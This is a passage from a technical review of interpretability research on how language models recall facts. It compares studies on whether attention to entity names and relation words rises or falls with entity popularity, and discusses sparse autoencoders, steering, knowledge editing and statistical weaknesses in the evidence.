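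Familiar names may get less attention because their vectors carry stronger content. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) cites work by Kang and colleagues in which entities that appeared more often in training had longer internal vectors. A smaller attention weight on a familiar name could then pass on just as much content. This explanation is uncertain too, because Llama models rescale each vector before it reaches the attention heads, so a longer vector doesn't automatically make a larger contribution. Bajpai and colleagues report only attention weights, so their data can't show whether popular subjects contributed less.

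Another possibility is that the heads have less to contribute once the answer has emerged. In that case, the attention gap should open after the layers where the popular batch converges. If the gap appears in earlier layers, convergence can't be its cause. Bajpai and colleagues have attention and convergence curves for the same models but don't relate them. A proper test would compare the two question by question, since batch averages can change together even when attention and convergence are unrelated on individual questions.

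This experiment doesn't give causal support to either interpretation, because Bajpai and colleagues observe the attention weights without changing them. They could have blocked attention to the subject to check whether accuracy falls less on popular questions than on rare ones.

### What the score leaves open

The score records only the highest-scoring constraint token, so it doesn't show whether the subject or the relation loses attention. Separate curves for the two would have shown this.

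The missing information about the receiving position creates a different problem. If the score is an average over all later positions, it includes attention from later tokens of the subject's own name. A rare name of four tokens has three that can attend to earlier parts of the name, and probably do so to assemble it, while a one-token name has none. The least popular batch could then score higher because its names are longer, before the model has retrieved any facts.

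Bajpai and colleagues also don't separate correct answers from wrong ones, although they scored answers for another test. The two batches almost certainly differ in accuracy. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* found that for the least popular subjects, only 5% of answers from Llama-3-8B, a newer model, were correct, and 1% were errors based on a real association with the subject. Both occurred mainly with popular subjects. The comparison is therefore between different mixtures of correct recall, plausible confusion and guessing.

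This may not explain the gap. Yuksekgonul and colleagues link correct answers with more attention to the subject. If that also holds here, the many errors in the least popular batch should lower its score, making the true gap larger than the reported one. But a model might also give an unfamiliar name a high weight without retrieving anything useful from it, which would widen the reported gap. Comparing only questions that the model answers correctly would test this.

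Even that wouldn't make popular and rare facts equivalent, because models often fail to recall rare facts that they have encoded. Calderon and colleagues found that popularity affected recall more than encoding in 10 of their 13 models; the exceptions were three small versions of Google's Gemma 3. A rare question that a model answers correctly may therefore be unusually easy for a rare question.

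### What the popular batch contains

The ranking makes it harder to conclude that well-known subjects get less attention. It averages the page views of subject and object, so an obscure subject can rank high if the answer is famous. A subject with 5,000 views and an answer with 400,000 have a mean of 202,500, which puts them above a pair with 150,000 each. The problem is probably worst for occupation, religion and sport, where many subjects share a few familiar answers. The most popular batch for sport could consist largely of people who play the same widely followed game.

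Famous answers could also speed up convergence. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that when models answer incorrectly, about 40% to 70% of the entities they name are more popular than the correct answer. Models seem to lean toward popular answers, which will more often be right in a batch selected partly for popular answers. The 16 examples may also help, since for sport or religion they are likely to include the correct answer. Gupta and colleagues found that when a task has a fixed set of possible answers, models bring those options to the top ranks within the first half of their layers and choose between them later. The convergence curves could partly reflect the first step.

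Page views are also an indirect measure of what a model has learned about a particular fact. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools that links entities to the training passages that mention them, provides a more direct one. On PopQA, the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer matched models' performance better than the subject's page views did. For example, a model may have seen a famous film's name very often but hardly ever seen who wrote it, because few texts mention the screenwriter. If attention falls because the model has memorised the fact, the number of shared passages is a better variable to test than page views.

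### No replication so far

Bajpai and colleagues submitted the only version of the preprint on 16 November 2024. The first author's pages on dblp, a computer science bibliography, and the ACL Anthology, an archive of language technology papers, list other work by the group but no journal or conference version of this study. There also seems to be no released code, replication on newer models or published critique.

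## Studies that find more attention to recognised entities, and why the results differ

Two other studies seem to contradict the finding that well-known entities get less attention, though not directly, because neither reports whether attention rises or falls with popularity. Yuksekgonul and colleagues linked correct answers with more attention to the entity's name, in the same Llama-2 family that Bajpai and colleagues used. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that recall heads attend more to a name when the model knows facts about the entity.

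### Predicting popularity from attention

Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked Llama-2 for the birth years of 13,631 basketball players from Wikidata and measured each player's popularity by number of site links. Gur Shelef and Kimmo Muurinen have at most ten, while Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant have at least 90. Site links measure general fame rather than fame as a player, so the singer R. Kelly, who is also on the list, has between 80 and 90.

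For their test of popularity they kept only the 4,022 players with at least 15 site links, because they saw less meaningful signal below that. They fitted a Lasso regression to half of these players. It predicts popularity as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{p} = b + \sum_{\ell,h} w_{\ell,h}\, A^{\ell,h}_{T,C}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the predicted number of site links, and $A^{\ell,h}_{T,C}$ is the attention weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the player's name. The regression learns $b$ and the coefficients $w_{\ell,h}$. Lasso minimises the prediction errors plus a penalty on large coefficients, and this penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Because the largest model has 5,120 attention weights per question and the training half contains only 2,011 players, a regression without the penalty could fit those players perfectly and still fail on new ones.

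On the other half of the players, the predicted popularity had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.65 with the true popularity in all three Llama-2 models. A Spearman correlation is 1 if two rankings put the players in the same order and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Attention to a player's name therefore carries a good deal of information about how famous the player is.

The coefficients can be negative, so famous players don't necessarily get more attention. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.10 to a player with 20 site links and 0.04 to a player with 80. The formula $120 - 1000A$ then predicts both link counts exactly, although the more famous player gets less attention. So a Spearman correlation of 0.65 is compatible with the result of Bajpai and colleagues. The signs of the coefficients would help to show whether attention rises or falls with fame, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues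 don't report them.

The regression could also predict popularity partly from name length, if less famous players tend to have names with more tokens and the number of tokens affects the weights.

### Predicting correct answers from attention

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also used the attention weights to predict whether each answer was correct. They judged the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two wrong answers score 0.6 and 0.1, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Plain accuracy would be misleading. The smallest model got only 18% of the birth years right, so a predictor that labelled every answer wrong would be right 82% of the time.

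The table gives the AUROC of four predictors on the basketball questions. Confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its own answer.

| Llama-2 model | Correct answers | Attention | Popularity | Confidence | Attention and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 18% | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 13B | 22% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 70B | 66% | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

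Attention predicts correctness better than popularity does in all three models, so it must carry some information about the answer beyond the player's fame. In the 7-billion-parameter model, 95% of answers in the lowest-scoring fifth were wrong, compared with 47% in the highest-scoring fifth. Attention nearly matches confidence in the two smaller models but falls well behind in the largest. Adding attention to confidence makes no visible difference on these questions.

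Attention helps more with some other relations. On questions about a person's citizenship, confidence was close to useless in the smallest model (0.51), while attention reached 0.71. On questions about a person's mother tongue, attention reached 0.98 and confidence 0.89. A score as high as 0.98 is a little suspicious. Names often hint at a language, and the model may do better with some languages than others, so the regression could be detecting types of names rather than successful recall.

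The choice of heads also seems to depend on the relation, at least in the largest model. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained one predictor on all relations together, its AUROC for the founding years of football teams fell from 0.77 to 0.71 in the 70-billion-parameter model, below the 0.76 for popularity, but stayed at 0.79 in the 7-billion-parameter model.

For the two smaller models, the weights from roughly the first half of the layers were nearly as informative on most datasets as those from all layers. Bajpai and colleagues' score peaks in the middle layers. The use of different layers therefore probably doesn't fully explain why the two studies disagree.

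### Whether correct answers get more attention

The regression for correct answers has the same problem with signs as the one for popularity. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' evidence for the direction of the relationship comes from contribution norms. They compared the 25 birth-year questions each model was most confident about with the 25 it was least confident about. The player's name contributed much more in the confident group, where the answers were mostly right. They then sorted all the questions by the name's total contribution across layers and found that accuracy rose with it. They point out that the opposite result, more attention to names the model was about to get wrong, would have been just as plausible in advance.

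They found a similar pattern between models of different sizes. They divided each model's total contributions by its maximum and compared the results question by question. On questions where the larger model drew relatively more on the name than the smaller one did, it was often the only one to answer correctly.

It is tempting to combine these findings. Models answer more questions correctly about popular players, and correct answers go with larger contributions from the name, so popular players should have larger contributions. This doesn't follow. If popularity $P$ and correctness $C$ have a correlation of $r_{PC}$, and attention $A$ and correctness have a correlation of $r_{AC}$, the correlation between popularity and attention can be as low as

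$$r_{PA} \ge r_{PC}\,r_{AC} - \sqrt{(1-r_{PC}^2)(1-r_{AC}^2)}$$

Mallen and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.4 between popularity and accuracy in the strongest GPT-3 model. If both known correlations are 0.4, the lowest possible correlation between attention and popularity is $0.16 - 0.84 = -0.68$, so attention could fall quite steeply as popularity rises. Attention must rise with popularity only if the squares of the two known correlations add up to more than 1, for example if both correlations are above 0.71.

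This could happen if models needed to attend less to famous names overall, but correct answers still came with more attention to the name among players of similar fame. Yuksekgonul and colleagues have the data to check this, since they recorded popularity, attention and correctness for the same players.

### Finding the directions for known and unknown entities

Ferrando and colleagues (ICLR 2025) instead began by asking whether a model has an internal signal for whether it knows an entity. They looked for one with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's vectors into simpler parts.

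The vector at a token mixes many properties, and its individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder approximates it as a sum of directions $d_j$ from a large learned collection:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j$$

The activation $a_j(x)$ measures how strongly direction $j$ is present in the vector $x$, and $b$ is a constant vector. Training penalises both the error of the approximation and the number of directions with a non-zero activation, so only a few are active at a time. Researchers hope that each direction then stands for one recognisable property. Ferrando and colleagues used ready-made autoencoders for the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, and later repeated the work on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

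They collected about 34,700 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked each model for several facts about each, such as a film's director or a player's birthplace. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. This rule limits the effect of lucky guesses. If a model guesses a city's country from the sound of its name but gets everything else wrong, they discard that city instead of counting it as known.

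They then measured how often each direction was active at the last token of known names and of unknown names. A direction that is active on 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones has a separation score of 0.75. They picked the direction, from any layer, whose lowest score across the four types of entity was highest, so that it couldn't just be detecting famous basketball players, for example. They picked a direction for unknown names in the same way.

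In Gemma 2 2B, the best separation scores levelled off around layer 9. The known direction is active on the film title "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The unknown direction is active on the invented titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

As a check, Ferrando and colleagues used the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Depending on the model, the known direction was active on 6% to 22% of the titles and the unknown direction on 53% to 76%.

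They also considered whether the directions only track how predictable the text is, since the later tokens of a famous name are easy to predict from the earlier ones. But in a large sample of web text, the correlation between the activation of either direction and the probability of the token was at most 0.067, so predictability alone can't account for the signal.

### How recognition changes attention

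To find the recall heads, Ferrando and colleagues ran the model on a known entity and an unknown one. They copied one head's output from the first run into the second and measured how far this moved the prediction towards the known entity's answer. In Gemma 2 2B, two heads mattered for all four types of entity. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the head in layer 18 promotes words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors", and the head in layer 20 promotes "NBA" and "basketball".

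Both heads gave more attention to the last token of a name when the entity was known. This is the most direct evidence against a general rule that memorised facts go with low attention to the subject. But the method selects heads that behave differently on known and unknown entities, so it may favour heads with a large attention gap, and two such heads don't show what a typical head does.

Next, Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the recognition signal causes the gap. They added a multiple $\alpha$ of a direction to the vector at the name's last token, a technique called steering:

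$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_j$$

Later heads compute that token's key from the changed vector, so its attention score changes as well. If we ignore normalisation and the layers in between, the score from the final position changes by

$$\Delta s = \frac{\alpha\; q_T \cdot (d_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

where $q_T$ is the query at the final position and $W_K$ is the matrix that turns vectors into keys. If the score of a token with a weight of 0.10 rises by 1, its exponential grows by a factor of 2.72 and its weight becomes $0.272 / (0.272 + 0.90) = 0.23$. A fairly modest change in the score can thus more than double the attention to a name.

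Steering with the known direction raised attention to the names of unknown entities, and steering with the unknown direction lowered attention to the names of known ones. The effect was strongest in the recall heads. Ferrando and colleagues also averaged the effect over all the heads from the steered layer onwards and compared it with the effect of steering along ten random autoencoder directions, using 100 prompts. The table shows in how many of the ten comparisons the known or unknown direction changed attention as expected and by significantly more than the random direction.

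| Model | Known direction raises attention | Unknown direction lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The exception is the unknown direction in Gemma 2 9B, which hardly lowered attention. The second-best unknown direction in that model passed 9 of the 10 comparisons, so a different direction may carry the effective signal, but this is weaker evidence because the second candidate was picked after the first one failed.

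These counts measure how reliable the effect is, not how large. The intervention was also strong. In a related experiment on refusals, Ferrando and colleagues used values of $\alpha$ between 400 and 550, which they said was about twice the length of the original vector. The value of 100 used for Gemma in the attention tests would then be roughly a third to a half of that length. Their results show that a recognition signal can control attention to the name, but not how much of the natural gap between known and unknown entities comes from it.

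### How the three designs differ

| | Bajpai and colleagues | Yuksekgonul and colleagues | Ferrando and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-2 | Llama-2 | Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 |
| Tokens tracked | Subject and relation words | Entity name | Entity name, in some tests only its last token |
| Treatment of heads | Average over heads, then maximum over words | Each head separately, or the sum of their contributions | Single recall heads, and averages over later heads |
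| Prompt | 16 solved examples, then the question | One question and the start of its answer | One statement to complete |
| Popularity measure | Mean page views of subject and object | Site links of the entity | None |
| Range | 50 most popular against 50 least popular questions per relation | 15 to about 140 site links for the popularity test | Known against unknown entities |
| Correctness | Right and wrong answers together | The outcome to predict | The basis for the two groups |

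The last row makes the conflict harder to explain. If correct answers come with more attention, the many errors in the least popular batch should lower its score, so some other difference must outweigh this effect.

### Relation words and specialised heads

The score of Bajpai and colleagues can fall even when attention to the subject rises, because it takes the maximum over both subject and relation words. Suppose the average weight on the country's name is 0.04 for an obscure country and 0.06 for Ireland, while the weight on "capital" is 0.09 in the question about the obscure country and 0.07 in the question about Ireland. The score falls from 0.09 to 0.07, although the better-known name gets more attention. This could be the simplest of the design differences to reconcile the results, but only if the relation word has the maximum weight in at least one of the batches.

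Averaging over heads could also hide a rise in attention if recognition affects only a few recall heads. There is decent evidence that heads specialise. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* compared classifiers that identify the relation in a text using what attention carries from the subject's last token. In four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, accuracy was about 60% when the researchers summed the contributions of all heads and about 65% when they kept the heads separate. The classifiers also worked better for relations whose signal was concentrated in fewer heads.

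The same researchers compared average attention weights with their classifier's token scores. In the examples they inspected, the token scores were highest on relation words, such as "crosses" in a sentence about a bridge, more often than the attention weights were. The comparison was informal, and none of their experiments varied entity popularity, but it supports the view that an average over heads is an imprecise measure.

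Averaging attention over many heads would normally shrink a gap rather than reverse it. For averaging alone to explain Bajpai and colleagues' result, many other heads would have to give famous names less attention while the recall heads gave them more. That is possible in Llama-2, but Ferrando and colleagues' steering tests make it less likely, because even the average over later heads mostly moved in the same direction as the recall heads.

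### Larger representations of well-known names

Bajpai and colleagues measured only attention weights, while Yuksekgonul and colleagues plotted contribution norms, which also depend on the length of each token's transformed vector. A well-known name might get a lower weight and still contribute more if its vector is longer, so both results could be right.

The evidence for this is mixed. Kang and colleagues found longer vectors for frequent entities, which suggests longer content, but Kobayashi and colleagues' results for common words in BERT suggest the opposite.

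Yuksekgonul and colleagues' comparison of weights and norms doesn't suggest a large difference either. Weights predicted better overall, but the two were close on questions about a single entity. For basketball players, both reached an AUROC of 0.81 in the smallest model. The largest gap was for citizenship in the same model, where norms reached 0.76 and weights 0.71. Similar AUROCs don't prove that weights and norms change with popularity in the same way, because the regression coefficients can take either sign.

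Longer content can't explain the conflict with Ferrando and colleagues, because they measured attention without the content it passes on and found more attention to known entities.

### Name length

Rare names usually have more tokens, which affects each study differently. In their comparison of recall heads, Ferrando and colleagues measure attention to the last token of the name. If attention is spread over several tokens of a long name, or the name ends in an uninformative piece like "Jr.", the last token gets less. Unknown entities would then seem to get less attention for a reason unrelated to recognition.

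Name length can't explain the effect of steering in their tests, because the name stays the same and only the vector at its last token changes. Without steering, name length may exaggerate the gap in attention between known and unknown names, which is a good reason to give the steering tests more weight than that comparison.

The bias could affect Bajpai and colleagues' results in either direction. It helps explain the higher scores for less popular questions only if having more tokens raises rather than lowers the maximum for a long name.

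### Solved examples in the prompt

The 16 solved examples in Bajpai and colleagues' prompts lower all the scores, but they affect the gap between the batches only if they draw more attention away from popular questions than from rare ones.

That could happen when the correct answer already appears in the examples, because heads at the final position might copy it from there and attend less to the subject. This probably happens more often in popular batches, especially for relations like sport, where many subjects share a few famous answers.

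Copying explains the gap less well for "capital", because most places have their own capital and the examples will rarely contain the right one. Bajpai and colleagues found the gap for this relation too, so the examples probably don't create it, though they may widen it for some relations. Running the same questions without examples, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues did with theirs, would test this directly.

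### Known and famous are different contrasts

Ferrando and colleagues sorted entities by what the model could answer about them, and Bajpai and colleagues sorted questions by page views. The two orderings overlap but aren't the same. A moderately famous player about whom the model knows two facts is in the same group as Michael Jordan in the first study, but the two might be at opposite ends of the ranking in the second if all the other players were also famous.

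The conflict seems to remain even if attention depends on recognition and not on fame, because the least popular batch ought to contain more unknown entities than the most popular one. If unknown names get less attention in Llama-2, as they do in Gemma 2, the least popular batch should have the lower score. Bajpai and colleagues found that it had the higher score.

The difference in contrast helps explain the differing results only if the model still knows most subjects in the least popular batch. This might be true for "capital", where the lowest-ranked subjects may be provinces or small states that appear in many texts. It seems less likely for "occupation", where they are probably people who are rarely read about. Checking which entities Llama-2 knows in each batch, using Ferrando and colleagues' rule of two correct facts, would show how widely this explanation can apply.

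### Could attention rise with recognition and then fall with fame?

Attention to a name may rise once the model recognises the entity, then fall again as the entity becomes very famous. This hypothesis would fit all three studies, but none of them tested it.

Suppose unknown names get an average weight of 0.03, recognised but not very famous names 0.09, and very famous names 0.05. Any mixture of recognised names then gets more attention than the unknown ones, as Ferrando and colleagues found. A batch of very famous names scores 0.05. If a share $u$ of the least popular batch is unknown and the rest is recognised, that batch scores

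$$0.03\,u + 0.09\,(1-u) = 0.09 - 0.06\,u$$

This is above 0.05 as long as $u$ is below two-thirds. With these numbers, Bajpai and colleagues' result appears if the model recognises more than a third of the least popular subjects. It may recognise fewer. In one study, Llama-3-8B, a newer model than theirs, answered only 5% of questions about the least popular subjects correctly. A model can recognise a name and still get the answer wrong, so the share it recognises may be higher, but the hypothesis would fail for relations where the model recognises almost none of the least popular subjects.

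The results of Yuksekgonul and colleagues are compatible with the hypothesis. Their popularity test leaves out players with fewer than 15 site links, where most of the rise would probably occur. Attention might only fall over the remaining range, in which case a regression with negative coefficients would still predict popularity well. Their finding that accuracy rises with the name's contribution includes the more obscure players, who make up about 70% of the data, so a fall among the few most famous players would barely affect that trend.

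Attention could also plausibly fall. Bajpai and colleagues found that answers to popular questions emerge in earlier layers, so later heads may have less left to retrieve. Ferrando and colleagues' known direction gives no obvious reason to expect a fall, since it raises attention when it is active. They didn't examine whether it becomes weaker for very famous entities.

A direct test would take the questions a model answers correctly for a single relation, keep only names with the same number of tokens, and fit a curve for each recall head:

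$$A = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log p + \beta_2 (\log p)^2$$

Here $A$ is the head's attention weight on the name and $p$ is the entity's popularity. The hypothesis predicts a negative $\beta_2$ and a peak, at $\log p = -\beta_1 / (2\beta_2)$, inside the range of the data. If the peak lies above the popularity of the most famous entities, attention rises with fame across the whole range, and the result of Bajpai and colleagues more likely comes from their score or their prompts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' basketball questions would suit this test because they use one relation, no solved examples and thousands of players with known popularity. Repeating the fit with contribution norms in place of attention weights would show whether very famous names pass on less information or only get a smaller weight.

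## How relation words are read, and what happens when they are neglected

A model could answer "What is the capital of Ireland?" incorrectly by neglecting either "Ireland" or "capital". If it neglected "Ireland", it might name another country's capital. If it neglected "capital", it might answer "euro" or "Irish", which are correctly associated with Ireland but are its currency and language. We would expect the second mistake if a famous name triggers memorised associations regardless of the rest of the question. Attention to relation words therefore needs a separate account, which the pooled attention score of Bajpai and colleagues can't provide.

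### How the relation reaches the final position

The most obvious route is for heads at the final position to attend directly to "capital" and pass on information from it. In the three-step account of recall, this happens before the answer is extracted, so the layer matters. Geva and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each token's vector in each layer contributed to the answer's score. The relation words were relevant in the first few layers, while the subject's tokens stayed relevant until about two-thirds of the way through the model. By the middle layers, the final position probably already holds the relation, so a low attention weight on "capital" in those layers could be normal even if the model makes full use of the word.

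No single layer seems to be decisive. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention to the non-subject tokens in only one layer of GPT-2, the prediction hardly changed. It got worse only when they blocked this attention in several neighbouring layers. They suggest that the model processes the relation over multiple layers. If so, a low attention weight in one layer would have little effect on the prediction.

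Information about the relation can also reach the final position through the subject's tokens. In the Irish question, "capital" comes first, so "Ireland" can attend to it. The vector at "Ireland" could then already favour Dublin over the euro, and the final position would need to attend only to that token. The word "of" could also carry information about the relation, although it isn't a constraint token. In a prompt like "Ireland has the capital city of", the relation words follow the subject, so "Ireland" can't attend to them.

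All ten of Bajpai and colleagues' wordings for "capital" put the relation words before the subject, but six of the ten for "occupation" put them after it, as in "What is [name]'s profession?" If the route through the subject matters, low direct attention to relation words should do less harm in the "capital" questions. The published curves can't show whether it does, because they average over all ten wordings.

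There is some evidence that little information takes this route. In *Relation Also Knows* (AAAI 2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues scrambled the relation words with noise, then restored one layer's update at one position at a time and measured how far the probability of the correct answer recovered. In GPT-2, the average recovery was 2.23 percentage points at the prompt's last token and only 0.04 at the subject's last token.

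I wouldn't rule out the route on this basis, because restoring one update leaves the rest of the computation scrambled. The average also seems to include prompts in which the relation comes after the subject, and in those the subject's vector can't contain the relation. Every route ends at the last token of the prompt, so a large effect there doesn't show how the information arrived. In Llama-2-7B even that effect was only 0.06 points.

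The 16 solved examples in Bajpai and colleagues' prompts offer a third route, because a model can infer the relation from them. They also draw attention away from the word being measured. If a head spreads a total weight of 0.17 evenly over 17 copies of "capital", the copy in the target question gets 0.01.

It is unclear how much models infer about the relation from such examples. Using examples with different relations would help to answer this, because the model would then need the relation words in the target question. If attention to those words rose and the gap between popular and rare entities closed, the low scores in the original prompts would look like a side effect of the examples.

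### Subject heads, relation heads and mixed heads

Attention weights don't show which answer a head supports. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, measured this by splitting each head's effect on the prediction among the tokens it attends to. Leaving aside normalisation, the effect of token $c$ on a possible answer $v$ is

$$s^h_c(v) = a^h_{T,c} \cdot u_v$$

where $a^h_{T,c}$ is the vector that head $h$ passes from token $c$ to the final position $T$, and $u_v$ is the column of the output matrix for $v$. The result is an amount added to the score of $v$ before the softmax. Unlike the contribution norm, it takes account of direction.

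Chughtai and colleagues ran 106 short prompts covering ten relations, mostly on Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They sorted the heads by where their support for the correct answer came from:

- **Subject heads** get more than ten times as much of it from the subject as from the relation words. They promote facts about the subject.
- **Relation heads** show the reverse ratio. They promote many answers of the right type, such as a range of countries, with little regard to the subject.
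- **Mixed heads** draw substantially on both.

The feed-forward networks at the final position also promote answers of the right type. These contributions add up, and the correct answer usually ranks first because both the subject and the relation support it. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", the model ranked Italy first, Albania second and Rome third. Albania is a country unrelated to the Colosseum, and Rome is the city where the Colosseum stands.

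Some subject heads promote the same fact regardless of the question, which Chughtai and colleagues describe as a "misfire". One promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the question is which country he is from. Another, which specialises in basketball players, attends strongly to Jordan's name under every relation they tried. They found only a handful of heads that attend more to the subject when the relation matches the type of fact they promote, and all of these heads deal with countries.

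The additive account differs from that of Geva and colleagues, in which the relation helps a head select the right attribute from the subject. In the additive account, the relation raises the scores of suitable answers without having to select an attribute, while the subject heads raise the scores of other facts about the subject as well. Neglecting the relation would then make it easier for one of those other facts to outscore the right answer.

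Chughtai and colleagues measured how much each group matters by removing its direct effect on the output and recording the rise in loss (the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability).

| Prompt ending | Original loss | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without feed-forward networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is in the country of" | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
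| "has the capital city of" | 1.41 | +67% | +206% | +91% | +223% |
| "has the primary macronutrient of" | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

For countries and capitals, losing the relation heads did far more damage than losing the subject heads. The opposite was true for the macronutrient prompts, so neglecting relation words probably does more harm for some relations than for others. Each row covers only 7 to 11 subjects, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable.

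Attention to a relation word can also carry information about the subject. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, one head attended only to the relation words in "plays the sport of" and still promoted basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked the relation words from attending to the subject, the head promoted the same set of sports for every player. Evidently, information about the player's sport had moved to the relation words before the head attended to them.

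They ran a similar test on six mixed heads in the smaller model, with three prompts per head. Blocking this path lowered the correct answer's rank in what the heads took from the relation words by an average of 167 places. Nearly all of that drop comes from one case, in which the answer already ranked around 22,600th. In the other 17 cases, the average drop was 9 places. The effect is real in some heads, but it is usually much smaller than the overall average suggests.

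So the model may use the relation even when the weight on "capital" is low, and a head that puts a high weight on the word may be taking other information from it.

### How a strong subject signal could win

The Colosseum prompt also shows how a relation could lose. One of the mixed heads, in layer 26, slightly prefers the wrong answer. From the subject's tokens it adds 1.110 to the score of Rome and 0.963 to that of Italy. Now imagine that relation heads add an amount $r$ to every country and nothing to cities, and that a factor $k$ scales the subject signal:

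$$\text{Italy} = 0.963\,k + r, \qquad \text{Rome} = 1.110\,k$$

Rome scores higher than Italy whenever $0.147\,k$ is larger than $r$. With $k = 1$ and $r = 0.30$, Italy leads by 1.263 to 1.110. If the relation signal $r$ drops to 0.10, Rome leads by 1.110 to 1.063. Rome also leads, by 2.775 to 2.708, if $r$ stays at 0.30 but the subject signal becomes two and a half times as strong. A famous subject could therefore cause this error even if the model gave the relation words as much attention as before.

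In the real model, other heads prevent the error. A mixed head in layer 23 adds a total of 1.257 to Italy and 0.938 to Rome, which is enough to outweigh the first head's bias toward Rome.

A strong subject signal is harmful only if it favours the wrong fact. If a model associates Ireland most strongly with Dublin, it could answer "What is the capital of Ireland?" correctly while ignoring the word "capital". High accuracy on the capitals of famous countries is poor evidence that a model uses the relation. A better test would ask about less prominent facts, such as the country's largest lake, and count how often the model answers "Dublin".

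### Relation information in knowledge editing

Liu and colleagues argue that accounts of recall have focused on the subject and neglected what the model retrieves from the relation. They call their work the first to examine this, although Chughtai and colleagues had already described relation heads. Their evidence is broadly consistent with the additive account. In GPT-2, the vector at the last relation token, which in their prompts is also the final position, accumulated answers of the right type up to about layer 36 of 48. Feed-forward networks contributed much more to this accumulation than attention did.

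They then applied the finding to knowledge editing, in which researchers change a single fact by altering a trained model's weights. A well-known method, ROME, makes the change at the subject's last token, in a fairly early layer. It often alters other facts about the same subject. After ROME was used to change Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese in GPT-2, the model also generated text in which he played for Shanghai Shenhua instead of FC Barcelona.

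Liu and colleagues attribute this to the location of the edit. In a prompt like "Lionel Messi is a native speaker of", the name comes before the relation words, so its vector is the same whatever relation follows. Their method, RETS, edits a later layer at the last relation token, where the model can combine subject and relation. It also adds a constraint to protect facts about other subjects.

The table compares the two methods on the CounterFact dataset. Each figure is the percentage of tests in which the desired answer was more probable than the competing one.

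| Model | Method | Other facts about the subject | Paraphrases of the edited fact | Same relation, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ROME | 41.1 | 96.4 | 76.0 |
| GPT-2 | RETS | 78.5 | 71.5 | 68.6 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 48.5 | 99.0 | 79.4 |
| GPT-J | RETS | 83.3 | 74.2 | 65.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | ROME | 53.6 | 93.4 | 77.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | RETS | 83.1 | 74.6 | 72.3 |

RETS protects other facts about the subject much better, by about 30 to 37 points, but it loses about 19 to 25 points on paraphrases and a smaller amount on other subjects. ROME is still clearly better for making an edit survive rewording. Without the extra constraint, RETS preserved only 35.1% of the facts about other subjects in GPT-2, so the relation position alone isn't enough for a precise edit.

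ROME in effect creates a subject signal strong enough to override the question. In GPT-2, the new answer beat the correct one on nearly 59% of unrelated facts about the edited subject. This is good evidence that the additive picture allows such errors, but an edit is artificial, so ordinary fame may not produce signals as strong.

In the Messi example, the model answered with a football club, Shanghai Shenhua, so it still used the relation. The edit seems to have added Chinese associations to Messi's vector, and the model then picked one that suited the question. Someone who saw only the wrong answer could easily mistake this for neglect of the relation words.

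### Similar activations for different relations

Bajpai and colleagues looked for confusion between relations in a different way. They compared what happens inside the feed-forward networks when Llama-2-70B answers questions about seven relations: place of birth, genre, producer, director, screenwriter, composer and author. For each pair of relations they took 50 questions per relation at the same level of popularity and computed the cosine similarity of the networks' internal activations:

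$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. It was higher for popular questions in almost all layers. Bajpai and colleagues conclude that the model has trouble keeping facts about different relations apart when the entities are well known.

Their significance test covers only layer 78 of 80. A one-sided Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances, gave $p = 0.097$. If popularity made no difference and the test's assumptions held, a result at least this strong in the predicted direction would occur almost 10% of the time. They accepted the result at the 90% confidence level, but it misses the usual 5% threshold. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.19.

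Even 0.097 may be too favourable. Seven relations form only 21 pairs, and each relation belongs to six of them, so the similarities aren't independent. Bajpai and colleagues also don't report tests for the other 79 layers. The direction is consistent across layers, which is somewhat reassuring, but neighbouring layers produce similar vectors, so they aren't separate confirmations.

Repeated subjects could explain part of the difference. The most popular batch may contain questions about the director, producer and screenwriter of the same few famous films. Two questions about one film should produce more similar activations than questions about two obscure films, however well the model distinguishes the relations. Comparing only questions about different subjects would remove this problem.

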